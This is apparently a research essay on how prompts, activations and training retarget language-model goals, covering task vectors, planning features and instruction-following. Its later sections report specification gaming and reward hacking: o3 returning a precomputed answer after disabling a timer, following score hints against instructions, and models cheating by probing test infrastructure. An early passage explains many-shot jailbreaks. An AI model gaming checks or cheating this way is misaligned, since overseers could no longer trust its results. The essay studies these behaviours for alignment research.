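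These results fit a mixed view, in which the prompt first selects a character and the character then takes on the objective. *R²A* (2026) splits a model's behaviour into selecting a persona and carrying it out, using a formula of the same form as the one at the start of this section. The two steps needn't happen in separate parts of the network. On the mixed view, the Assistant is a character who mostly wants what the user asks for, so it usually adopts the goal in a prompt unchanged. This would explain why the two accounts are hard to tell apart in ordinary use.

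Setting an objective differs from selecting a character when the Assistant refuses a request, which a pure problem-solver would have no reason to do. The two also differ in many-shot jailbreaks, where an attacker fills the prompt with examples of the Assistant complying with harmful requests until it complies with a new one. The examples don't change the request, but they are overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything. A developer can thus retarget a model by changing the goal or the character, and changing the character can bring in goals that nobody wrote down. The scheming snippets suggest that a developer can also change the character by accident, with a sentence meant only to make an agent more persistent.

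### Whether the character survives more training

Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect the Assistant to account for most of a system's behaviour. Post-training may mainly draw out abilities the model already has, and simulated characters are a convenient way to produce the behaviour it rewards. More post-training weakens the first reason. AlphaZero learned chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone, so its goal of winning can't have come from a character in a text. The second reason may fail when the tasks no longer resemble anything a person does, such as operating hundreds of factories from raw sensor data.

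Their impression is that the model didn't become a worse guide during 2025, although post-training grew substantially that year. They still think the model could plausibly become much less useful. Text about earlier chatbots might counteract this by giving later language models an increasingly rich idea of what an AI assistant is like.

One commenter on the post suggested that heavy training might distort the Assistant gradually, for example by stretching its idea of honesty to allow convenient falsehoods, without creating a second agent behind it. A prompt could then still address the same character, but a developer could no longer guess its goals from the people and stories it was originally based on.

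## What a prompted goal changes inside the network

In the delivery example, the word "cheapest" changed the network's activations as well as the route. It may have set a compact variable that later computation uses as its target, or it may have had many small effects that don't combine to form a goal. Researchers who look inside the network may find that it represents the goal, that overwriting this representation redirects the model, or that a search uses the representation as its target. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

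### Reading activations and overwriting them

While a language model runs, it keeps a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, for each token. Each layer adds to it:

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + m_ℓ + Σ_j a_{ℓj}

Here h_ℓ is the token's vector after layer ℓ. The a's are the outputs of attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and m_ℓ is the output of a small network that processes each token separately. The open model Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each of these vectors contains 4,096 numbers.

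Probing means training a small decoder on these vectors. To look for the goal in the delivery example, a researcher could record the vector at the end of a few thousand requests, label each one "speed" or "cost", train the decoder on most of them and test it on the rest. High accuracy would show that the vectors contain the information, but not that the model uses it. For a prompted goal, high accuracy would be unsurprising, because the word "cheapest" is in the text and the vectors would almost certainly carry some trace of it.

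Patching tests whether the information has an effect. The researcher runs the model on the "cheapest" request and saves a vector, then runs it on the "soonest" request and overwrites the matching vector with the saved one. If the model then gives the toll-free route, the vector carries the goal. A related method, steering, adds a vector to the existing one instead of replacing it. A successful patch doesn't show what the later layers do with the goal. They might compare routes, or they might simply avoid motorways when "cheap" is active.

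### Examples condensed into a vector

The best evidence for a compact variable comes from prompts that show a task by example. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model writes "Yellow". Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that the model first works out the task and then applies it:

T([S, x]) = f(x; θ(S))

where T is the model, S is the set of examples, x is the new word, and θ(S) is a "task vector" that depends only on the examples. They tested this as follows.

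1. They ran the model on the examples followed by an unrelated word, such as "Plum", so that the vector couldn't contain the answer for corn.
2. They saved the vector at the final arrow, partway through the layers.
3. They ran the model on "Corn →" with no examples.
4. They overwrote the arrow's vector with the saved one at the same layer and let the remaining layers finish.

Across 18 simple tasks, models given the patch instead of the examples kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy they had with the examples. With neither, accuracy was only 10 to 20%. Hendel and colleagues also inserted vectors that contradicted the prompt.

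| Task shown in the prompt | Task of the inserted vector | Accuracy on the prompt's task, no patch | Accuracy on the inserted task, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the next letter | Change to upper case | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Give the last item in a list | Give the first item | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Change a verb to the past tense | Change it to the "-ing" form | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The model mostly followed the vector, although the examples for the other task were still in its context.

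Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the task to particular attention heads. They shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed a task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on unshuffled examples and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They added up the average outputs of the most influential heads to get a function vector, using 100 of the 5,120 heads in Llama 2 70B.

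Adding this vector to a prompt without examples raised that model's average accuracy on six tasks from 8.2% to 83.8%, counting only words the model got right when given ten examples. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J, an older model, completed 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means' with an antonym 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% of the time with it. The effect fell sharply when the researchers added the vector in late layers, which suggests that the vector triggers a procedure that later layers carry out.

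In the map S(u, x) = p, the vector corresponds to u and the remaining layers to S. So these models represent the task compactly, and overwriting that representation redirects them. But the "plan" p is a single word, such as a capital city or a plural, which a network can produce by recall, so none of these experiments requires a search.

### What the vector leaves out

A single vector can't encode every task. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that an inserted task vector works like one averaged example. In a simplified network, this limits the model to mappings that send every input to a multiple of the same vector, so it can't map x to y and also y to x unless y equals x or −x.

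They tested this prediction on Llama-7B with tasks that run in both directions. With a task vector, the model changed letters to upper case with 91% accuracy and to lower case with 99%. When the task was to swap a letter's case, accuracy was 100% with examples in the prompt but 55% with a task vector. In the task vector condition, the model gave the right letter but was close to guessing its case. Task vectors worked much better for copying and antonyms, which roughly correspond to the two exceptions.

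These experiments specify the task by example, but users normally write instructions. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". When the prompt contained no instruction, the vectors raised accuracy in the best models from below 20% to above 50%, so written instructions also produce vectors that researchers can move to another prompt.

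However, the instruction and the examples mostly relied on different attention heads. Of the 20 most influential heads for each, only four were the same in the 8-billion-parameter Llama models and seven in the 3-billion-parameter ones. This overlap is more than chance would give, since the larger models have about a thousand heads, but far less than we would expect if the models represented the task in one place whether it came from an instruction or examples. Someone who tried to overwrite the goal by changing only the heads that examples use could miss much of what the instruction contributed.

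The format of the prompt also changes the function vector. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found that vectors for the same concept point in nearly unrelated directions when one comes from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. Some attention heads represent the concept in much the same way in every format, but these are mostly not the heads that drive the answer. The top 20 heads of each kind had at most four in common.

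In one test, the model had to continue a prompt that mixed antonyms with French translations and ended with "salty". An antonym vector built from English examples made "sweet" much more likely. One built from French examples promoted the beginnings of French antonyms, and one built from multiple-choice examples mainly promoted an opening bracket. A vector built from the format-independent heads promoted "sweet" with all three kinds of examples. Such vectors usually had weaker effects, however, so the best heads for reading the concept are not the best ones for changing the behaviour.

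Changes of wording do less damage than changes of format. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested six models on 12 tasks with eight phrasings each. For the strongest tasks, a vector from one phrasing lost less than 10 percentage points when applied to another. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked even though applying the model's own output step to earlier layers rarely produced the right answer. Trained decoders recovered the answer in five of those 10. Steering worked best on tasks that the model could already partly do without examples, so the vectors seem to redirect abilities rather than add them.

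### A rhyme chosen before the line

To find something more like planning, researchers need a task in which the target affects the steps leading to it. Rhyming verse is convenient because a poet can pick the last word first and then write a line that leads up to it. In Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked it for the next line. It wrote that the man's hunger was like a starving rabbit.

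The researchers decomposed the activations into features, which are patterns that a separately trained network picks out and people can often label. Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. These rabbit features also promoted the features that precede comparisons such as "like a".

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The new line no longer contained a comparison, so the planned word had shaped the middle of the line. They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. One poem about rain ended with "a timid hare" after a "rabbit" injection, which suggests that the features carry some of the word's meaning as well as the word itself.

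Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found that the effect extends beyond one commercial model to 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, although it was weaker in the small ones. They took the average difference between activations at the ends of lines with two different rhymes and added it to the activations at a single token. In one couplet, this changed the end of a line from "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a golden light".

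To check whether steering had also changed the middle of the line, the researchers deleted the first line and the steered line's final word, then let the model fill in the ending again. The model returned to the new rhyme about as often as it returned to the original rhyme in unsteered lines. In question answering, steering towards a different noun also changed the article before it from "an" to "a". In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads accounted for 59 to 93% of the steering effect in four rhyming examples but contributed little to question answering, so the model's plans don't seem to be stored all in one place.

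These experiments are good evidence that a model represents a target in advance and that replacing the target changes the words leading up to the ending as well as the ending itself. They are weaker evidence for search, because the model had at least two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit", but nobody showed it comparing possible lines. A network trained on a lot of verse could have learned which words tend to lead to "rabbit", as a goal-conditioned policy learns which actions suit which goal.

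The planned word is also only a subgoal of writing the rhyming couplet that the prompt requests. An injected "green" could end the line even where it didn't rhyme, and in those cases the later computation followed the subgoal without checking it against the larger goal. Wentworth proposes overwriting the outermost goal of an internal search, and these interventions did not change that goal.

### A blurred map of a maze

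Navigation is a longer task with a known best solution. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (ICML 2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had the open reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B walk through grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The prompt showed the whole grid as text and told the model to reach the square marked G in as few steps as possible. The researchers used the A* search algorithm to find the optimal moves and compared each of the model's moves with them. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

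They then trained probes to predict whether a square held a wall, open space, the agent or the goal, using the square's coordinates and the model's activations from just before it began to reason. A small nonlinear network was right about 70% of the time, while a linear probe reached 39% at best. The decoded map was blurred, with several squares around the true goal also labelled as the goal, but the nonlinear probe's single best guess at the goal's location was less than two squares off on average. The theorem that general agents contain world models suggests that a capable navigator would have some such map, but not that a probe could read it.

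After the model had reasoned, the map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, but a second probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Before reasoning, this probe also predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. A small part of the route is therefore already present before the model writes any reasoning.

Arghal and colleagues found that 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. They conclude that many failures come from a mistaken internal picture of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal. This is plausible, but the figure probably overstates how often it happens. Among moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 61% to 87%, depending on grid size, were optimal on the real grid, so the probe often failed to recover information that the model had. A wrong move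 can also match a wrong map by chance, especially on open grids, where two of the four moves are often equally good.

The patching results provide less support for a compact goal variable. The researchers made pairs of grids in which moving the agent or the goal changed the best move, and copied activations from one grid to the other. Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Patching all layers at once did change it, if the patch covered the grid's own tokens or the token just before the answer. But overwriting every layer at the grid's tokens is close to showing the model a different grid. The experiment tested only three layers individually, so a more selective patch may exist, but nobody has found a single place in this model where overwriting the goal's location redirects the route.

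A key could also pull the agent off course from its stated goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In a maze with two equally short routes and a key on one of them, it collected the key 67.3% of the time. Its success rate was 71.4%, compared with 75.5% in the same maze without a key.

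Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from games to associate keys with progress. The prompt may also have contributed, because it explained at length how keys open doors and stressed the need to pick up the key first. Either way, something in the context besides the instruction to reach G also acted as a target.

### A game agent with no goal to overwrite

Bush's *Searching for Goals* studies a transformer with about 5 million parameters, trained by reinforcement learning to play Craftax without a prompt. Craftax is a two-dimensional game in which players gather resources, craft tools and fight monsters. It rewards a long series of achievements, so a player benefits from switching between subgoals. Bush wanted to find the agent's current subgoal and replace it.

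Linear probes on the activations predicted the agent's likely subgoals accurately, but so did the same kind of probe on the raw game observation. A player who has wood and stands next to a crafting table will probably craft something, and a probe can predict this from the observation alone. Steering with the probes' vectors didn't make the agent pursue other goals. Bush concludes that the agent doesn't represent its goals explicitly. That conclusion goes a little further than the test supports, because the test used only linear probes. In GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe would have missed most of the map that a nonlinear one found.

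Changing the weights worked better. Bush further trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as one for killing cows, with a penalty that kept most weights near their old values. Transplanting only the most-changed weights (between 500 and 50,000) into the original agent made it do as well on the new reward as the fully retrained copy.

Transplanting the weights redirects the agent, but it isn't much like writing a new goal into a slot. Someone first has to train the agent on each new goal, and each goal has its own set of weights. Bush interprets the result as strengthening reflexes the agent already had, such as approaching nearby cows, and found no long-range planning that could be aimed elsewhere. Bush suggests that agents built on language models may be easier to redirect, because training on text may already have given them goals about anything a person would want to specify.

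Long-range planning can arise in such networks without a way to retarget it. *Searching for Goals* also describes an earlier agent that learned, again by reinforcement learning alone, to search in both directions within its activations. However, its environment had no feasible way to give that search a different goal.

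## Instruction-following after training on outcomes

A language model can get a new goal from any prompt, unlike the Craftax agent. But outcome-based reinforcement learning may make it less likely to follow all the instructions in the prompt. For example, a user may want a correct answer in French or in under 100 words. These requirements are part of the target, so a model that solves the problem but ignores them has only partly followed the request.

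### What the reward leaves out

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a problem with a 100-word limit. It keeps to the limit in 40 attempts, of which 12 are correct, and exceeds it in 60, of which 30 are correct.

| What earns the reward | Average reward within the limit | Average reward over the limit | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct answer | 0.30 | 0.50 | The model keeps to the limit less often |
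| A correct answer within the limit | 0.30 | 0 | The model keeps to the limit more often |

The first reward would neither encourage nor discourage following a condition that doesn't affect accuracy, such as writing in capitals. Ordinary mathematics problems contain no such conditions, so if training on them makes a model less compliant, this is a side effect of something else it learned, such as writing at much greater length. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) similarly reports that rewarding small Qwen models for their answers didn't ensure that their written reasoning affected the answer or pointed clearly to it.

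### Mathematics problems with conditions attached

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MathIF, a benchmark that measures how well reasoning models follow instructions while solving math problems. Its 420 problems range from primary-school word problems to competition mathematics. Each comes with one, two or three conditions that a program can check, such as using no commas, answering in Chinese or ending with a fixed phrase. The strict score is the share of responses that meet all their conditions, whether or not the answer is right. The soft score gives partial credit, so meeting two of three conditions earns 0.67.

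Of 23 open reasoning models, Qwen3-14B did best, with a strict score of 50.71% and a soft score of 67.06%. Size was a poor predictor of score, as Qwen3-4B scored 44.05% and a 70-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored 41.43%. The conditions also made most models worse at the mathematics, with Qwen3-14B's accuracy falling from 71.43% to 64.29%.

Fu and colleagues also found that fewer responses were both correct and compliant than were only one of the two, and took this as a sign that models sacrifice one for the other. This is weak evidence, because the same pattern can appear when correctness and compliance are unrelated. Qwen3-0.6B was correct on 32% of the problems and compliant on 28%, so by chance alone about 9% of its responses would be both, 23% only correct and 19% only compliant.

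The models differ in many ways besides their reasoning training, so the researchers also ran a controlled comparison. They trained four Qwen2.5 models on the same set of mathematics problems, using imitation of a stronger model's long solutions, reinforcement learning on final answers, or both. The table gives strict scores as percentages.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
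|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.00 | 15.95 | 9.28 | 9.76 |
| Imitation | 7.86 | 7.86 | 7.86 | 8.09 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 7.86 | 7.62 | 7.14 | 8.57 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 9.52 | 10.48 | 8.33 | 7.85 |
| The same, with a format bonus | 10.95 | 14.52 | 7.62 | 7.86 |

Without the format bonus, a small extra reward for using the markers that separate reasoning from the answer, every kind of training lowered compliance, while mathematical accuracy nearly always rose. Most of the drops were tiny; a fall from 10.00% to 9.52%, for example, is a difference of two problems. Only Qwen2.5-7B lost much, and it lost more from imitation than from rewarding outcomes. It went from 67 compliant responses to 44 with reinforcement learning and to 33 with imitation. The bonus recovered most of the 7B model's loss, even though the markers have nothing to do with commas or Chinese,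 but it didn't help the two mathematics models.

### Longer reasoning and a reminder at the end

Compliance also fell as reasoning got longer. This could be because harder problems need more reasoning, so Fu and colleagues lengthened the reasoning artificially by adding the word "Wait" each time a small model was about to stop. The model's soft score on primary-school problems fell steadily as the number of forced continuations rose from two to eight.

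The researchers then varied the length limit during reinforcement learning, giving no reward to responses that exceeded it. Before this training, the model scored 17.14% on strict instruction compliance and averaged 36.13% on mathematics benchmarks. Training with a 1,000-token limit raised compliance to 19.05% but lowered the mathematics average to 28.73%, while an 8,000-token limit lowered compliance to 14.29% and raised the mathematics average to 39.82%.

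One possible reason is that long reasoning puts a lot of text between the condition and the answer. When Fu and colleagues repeated the condition at the end of the reasoning, Qwen3-32B's strict score rose from 43.81% to 59.29%, while its accuracy fell from 70.00% to 63.81%. So this model could meet many of the conditions it had missed. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, another of the three models tested, fell from 51.90% to 30.00% in accuracy, and its soft score rose by less than one point. Fu and colleagues call the loss in accuracy modest, but that description doesn't fit this model.

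### Instructions about the reasoning itself

A user may also want to control how a model reasons, for example by asking for reasoning in a language they can read. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six open models follow such instructions, using 300 questions and six kinds of instruction. Each model received each instruction twice, once for the reasoning and once for the main response. The models complied in 57.3% of main responses but only 15.6% of reasoning traces. Even the best model, Qwen3-235B, complied in only 25.0% of its reasoning traces.

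Compliance depended heavily on the instruction. DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language, but no model reasoned entirely in capitals or in JSON, a structured data format. Telling models that they had failed and letting them try again raised compliance by 16.6 points on average. Fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on 238 corrected examples raised its compliance from 11% to 27%, while its accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. With more examples and longer training, compliance reached 44% and accuracy fell to 68%.

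The instruction not to reason conflicts most directly with training that rewards correct answers. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this instruction on six widely used models in *Thinking Inertia*. With its thinking mode switched off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote out its reasoning in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions. Across five of the models, a strict instruction to give only the answer raised the share of answer-only responses from almost none to about 40%, and accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. Breaking the instruction helps a model get the right answer, so training that rewards right answers would favour breaking it. The study didn't test whether such training caused the behaviour.

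### How much reinforcement learning is to blame

Kwon and colleagues suggest that models may follow instructions poorly in their reasoning because training rewards their answers and gives little weight to the reasoning. They had no before-and-after comparison, but *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* reports one. Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-8B-Base with rewards for correct mathematics and another with rewards for meeting conditions, then tested both on prompts from MathIF and ReasonIF.

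| Test | Training reward | Correct (%) | Compliant (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathIF | None | 35.9 | 25.0 | 9.4 |
| MathIF | Mathematics | 47.2 | 25.3 | 11.8 |
| MathIF | Conditions | 37.7 | 43.1 | 14.8 |
| ReasonIF | None | 46.7 | 23.9 | 10.9 |
| ReasonIF | Mathematics | 52.2 | 23.5 | 12.6 |
| ReasonIF | Conditions | 43.8 | 39.1 | 17.1 |

Training on mathematics left compliance almost unchanged, as we would expect, since the reward did not depend on it. The model was already bad at following instructions about its reasoning before this training. The share of responses that were both correct and compliant is also close to what we would expect if correctness and compliance were independent (for the untrained model on MathIF, 35.9% of 25.0% is 9.0%). So there is little sign of a trade-off between them, although differences in difficulty between problems could hide one.

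On IFEval, a general instruction-following test with 541 prompts, mathematics training raised the model's average compliance by 6.5 percentage points. But the share of prompts on which the model complied at least once in 32 attempts fell by 9.8 points. Reinforcement learning caused the same narrowing in the pass@k experiments. This matters for later training because a reward can't reinforce compliance that never occurs.

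Rewarding only conditions also hurt the model's performance in mathematics. It began to open its responses with an answer instead of working step by step, and it solved fewer problems over many attempts. Making it start with a step-by-step opening recovered some of the loss, so the training seems to have changed the model's choice of method more than its ability. Wei and colleagues ran each kind of training only once per model, so small differences may be due to chance.

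Reasoning can also affect compliance without any change to the weights. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) tested 15 models and found that explicit reasoning can lower compliance. Using reasoning only where a classifier predicted it would help brought substantial gains. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) compared the same models with thinking mode on and off. On IFEval, thinking lowered the scores of five Qwen3 models by 0.55 to 3.52 points but raised those of three of the four Hunyuan models. In both families, thinking improved compliance with conditions that involve counting or organising the whole answer, but reduced it for conditions on exact form, where one stray comma means failure. Much of the reduction on exact-form conditions in the Qwen3 models disappeared when Senthil Kumar compared only answers of similar length.

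### Rewarding compliance as well

The obvious remedy is to include compliance in the reward. Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Trade-off*, do this without a stronger model as a judge. If an instruction has k conditions, the reward is

R = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k

where each r measures how well the response meets one condition. A program checks conditions such as a word limit. For vaguer ones, such as imitating an author's style, a small classifier estimates the probability that the response complies.

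The classifier learns from the model's own responses. The researchers add conditions to a request one at a time and have the model respond to each version. The response to the version with a new condition is used as an example of meeting that condition, and the response to the previous version as an example of not meeting it. Adding conditions gradually also gives the model easier requests to learn from. The training data also includes mathematics and science problems, for which only a correct answer earns a reward.

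This training raised the IFEval score of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs from 61.7% to 71.7%, and that of a newer 8-billion-parameter model from 79.7% to 87.1%. The 7-billion-parameter model also improved from 55.2 to 60.7 on a benchmark with kinds of conditions it hadn't been trained on. Its average on six tests of reasoning and knowledge stayed at 52.0, although its score on the 2025 AIME fell from 38.7% to 36.0%. The training never rewards a correct answer and compliance on the same problem, so these results don't show how well the model would combine them on a benchmark like MathIF.

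AI developers use broader versions of the same remedy. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-32B scored 73.0% on IFEval after reinforcement learning on reasoning. After fine-tuning on a mixture of tasks and reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, it scored 85.0%. Its score on the 2024 AIME fell from 83.8% to 81.4%, a loss the developers accepted to make the model more versatile.

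*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) shows that models rewarded for compliance can meet more conditions while giving worse answers. For example, a model asked for a 50-word poem without commas might meet both conditions but write something that barely resembles a poem. To preserve quality, the paper's method adds a bonus based on how likely the response is. In models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, it improved compliance and kept quality close to or above its level before training.

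### Whether newer models still face the trade-off

MathIF tested mostly small models from 2025 or earlier, many of them trained heavily on mathematics, so its scores are weak evidence about current frontier models. IFBench, which uses 58 kinds of conditions chosen to differ from those common in training, is a better guide. Grok 4.3 has the highest score on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, at 83.3%, so even the top model still fails about one time in six. These scores may be too high, because Yoon and colleagues found that frontier models can get full credit for responses with little real content.

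The best evidence that training on outcomes need not weaken instruction-following comes from NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open model that uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. The model scored 82.9% on IFBench, close to the leaders, and reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Its developers began reinforcement learning with checkable instructions, which brought its IFBench score to 83.13%, so later training on code and other tasks lowered the score by only about 0.2 points. Some stages still interfered with each other, and the developers had to restore lost abilities by training the model to match earlier versions of itself.

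A model can therefore be good at both, but only if its developers train for both. The remaining trade-offs are small in Qwen3 and large when the instruction is to stop reasoning. Benchmarks of this kind also can't test some instructions because, as *The Compliance Gap* (2026) points out, they can check only what appears in the output. If a user tells an agent to read every file individually, the final text may look the same whether or not the agent did.

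### Ignoring a condition and pursuing another goal

A model that solves a MathIF problem but uses commas is still doing most of what the user asked. It may have lost track of the condition, as agents lose instructions over long runs, or it may be unable to meet it while solving the problem. Neither explanation requires a competing goal. To measure goal fixity, the prompt would have to name a different aim. A user writing a multiple-choice quiz might ask for a plausible wrong answer to a problem, for example. A model that kept giving the right answer would be pursuing the aim it was trained on, while one that gave a good wrong answer would be retargetable in this respect, even if it used commas. (Models that pursue a score against their instructions are a separate and more worrying case.)

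Training on mathematics alone gives a model no practice at retargeting, because every problem calls for a correct answer. As in the gamble between A and B, the model has to use the instruction only if the reward depends on it. In a small-scale example, Qwen3 was trained to switch reasoning on or off according to a flag in the conversation, and its accuracy at this rose from 88.7% to 98.9% after the final stage of reinforcement learning. The flag is an instruction about reasoning, like those that models usually ignored in ReasonIF, but here the reward depended on following it. Training on varied goals could strengthen retargeting in the same way, although these experiments mainly varied the conditions on an answer, not its purpose.

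## Pursuing the score instead of the instruction

A model trained on outcomes may also learn to pursue the score, whatever the prompt asks for. Suppose a coding model is trained on 1,000 tasks. In 980 of them, it can pass the tests only by writing the program that the prompt describes. In the other 20, the tests are flawed, and a few lines that look up the expected output also pass. A model that follows instructions and a model that does whatever passes will behave identically on the 980 sound tasks, but the second will score higher on the other 20, so training slightly favours it. The model's target would then be the score, and the prompt would matter only as evidence of what scores well. The model would still look easy to retarget, because following the prompt usually scores well.

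Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, define this kind of specification gaming, also known as reward hacking, as an attempt with

R_proxy = 1 and R_true = 0

where R_proxy is the reward used in training, such as passing the tests, and R_true is 1 only if the attempt solves the original problem. Gaming alone doesn't show goal fixity, since the model may have misread the request. A test of fixity needs an instruction that points away from the score.

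### A hint against an instruction

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026) describes such a test. The prompt tells the model what to output, but a separate field contains a hint that an odd number will earn the reward, contrary to the instruction. The gaming rate is how often the model follows the hint. The researchers compared three versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. Two were checkpoints, copies saved early and late in reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities. The third was the production model, which had also been through safety training.

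The late checkpoint followed the hint most often, the early one less often, and production o3 least often. Rewording the instruction changed the rates considerably, but the late checkpoint consistently gamed the most.

The model didn't follow the hint when the field had a negative name, such as "cost" or "loss", but over training it increasingly followed hints about a "score" or "grade". This suggests that it wasn't just using any conspicuous hint. The late checkpoint even decoded a hint written in a notoriously unreadable programming language, entirely in its reasoning, and then followed it. It still sometimes followed hints however emphatically it was told that the developers didn't want this. Every checkpoint got the same prompts, so their strangeness can't by itself explain why the rate rose, though it may leave unclear what their writer wanted.

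OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that, over the same training, o3 reasoned more and more about how its tasks were graded, in environments as different as engineering tests and games. In an impossible coding task, for example, it reasoned about whether hidden tests would catch its workaround. It also searched more often for a grader it assumed existed. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in at least one environment the reasoning stayed about the same length.

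Commenters under the toy-environment post asked whether safety training had undone this tendency or only masked it. Someone replied that it was "definitely not completely undone", because production o3 still games tests.

### Eight settings, before and after training

An artificial choice between two numbers is weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary work. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) has eight settings that are closer to ordinary work, although the two multiple-choice settings are also artificial.

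| Setting | The job | How a model can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Data entry | Complete several tasks, one of which has an empty description | Invent an answer in the right format |
| Sales | Record valid sales, which fall short of the quota | Log an invalid sale |
| Customer service | Give each customer a link for rating the service | Leave out the link for angry customers |
| Email assistant | Pick out the emails worth reading | Hide one that recommends a rival assistant |
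| Coding, easy and hard | Solve a problem whose tests include a wrong one | Write code that passes the wrong test too |
| Multiple choice, two versions | Choose the correct or acceptable option | Choose a wrong or harmful option that scores higher |

For customer service and email, the gaming rate is the difference between two rates. If a model omits the link for 30% of angry customers and 10% of friendly ones, its gaming rate is 20%.

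The researchers tested four pairs of open models, each a model before and after reasoning training: DeepSeek V3 and R1, Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2, Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B, and two stages of OLMo-3-32B. Gaming rose in every pair, by 32% to 170%. These are relative increases, so a 170% rise would take a rate from 10% to 27%. The smallest rise was in OLMo, whose earlier version had already learned to imitate the outputs of reasoning models. Averaged over the models, gaming rose by 301% in the coding settings, which include data entry, and by 43% in the others.

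The developers changed other things besides rewarding outcomes, such as giving R1 examples of readable reasoning, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of those rewards. Some of the earlier models also couldn't get far enough in data entry to game it, so part of the 301% rise is probably a gain in ability. Ability is a weaker explanation for the 43% rise in the other settings, where leaving out a link takes no skill. That rise suggests that the training changed the models' tendencies as well as their abilities.

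More reasoning at run time had a weaker effect. Overall, all six models gamed the score more at high effort than at low effort, but the difference was within the margin of error for three of them. Every model also gamed it less at high effort in at least one setting.

### Telling a model not to cheat

If a prompt could fully replace the target, forbidding an exploit should stop the model from using it. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues named the exploit and prohibited it, gaming fell in every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which already gamed rarely. Gaming dropped almost to zero in the sales setting but fell much less in the coding settings. These results probably overstate how well prohibitions work in practice, since users can't normally list every exploit in advance.

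METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one broad set of tasks but in every run on one AI research task. On another task, which asked for a fast program, o3 found the answer the scorer had already computed, disabled the mechanism needed to time the program properly, and returned that answer.

METR added instructions to one of the research tasks and ran o3 20 times with each. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat or not to reward hack had a "nearly negligible" effect, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with real-world consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. METR concedes that the scenario was contrived, and o3 might behave differently if it believed the stakes were real.

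Prohibitions seem to work better on newer models. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% with the ordinary prompt to 8.5% with a prompt that listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Some of the cheating under the ordinary prompt may have been misunderstanding, because it included looking up published solutions, which only the stricter prompts explicitly forbade. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest prompt, and four cheated more when told not to. The cheating also shifted from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure.

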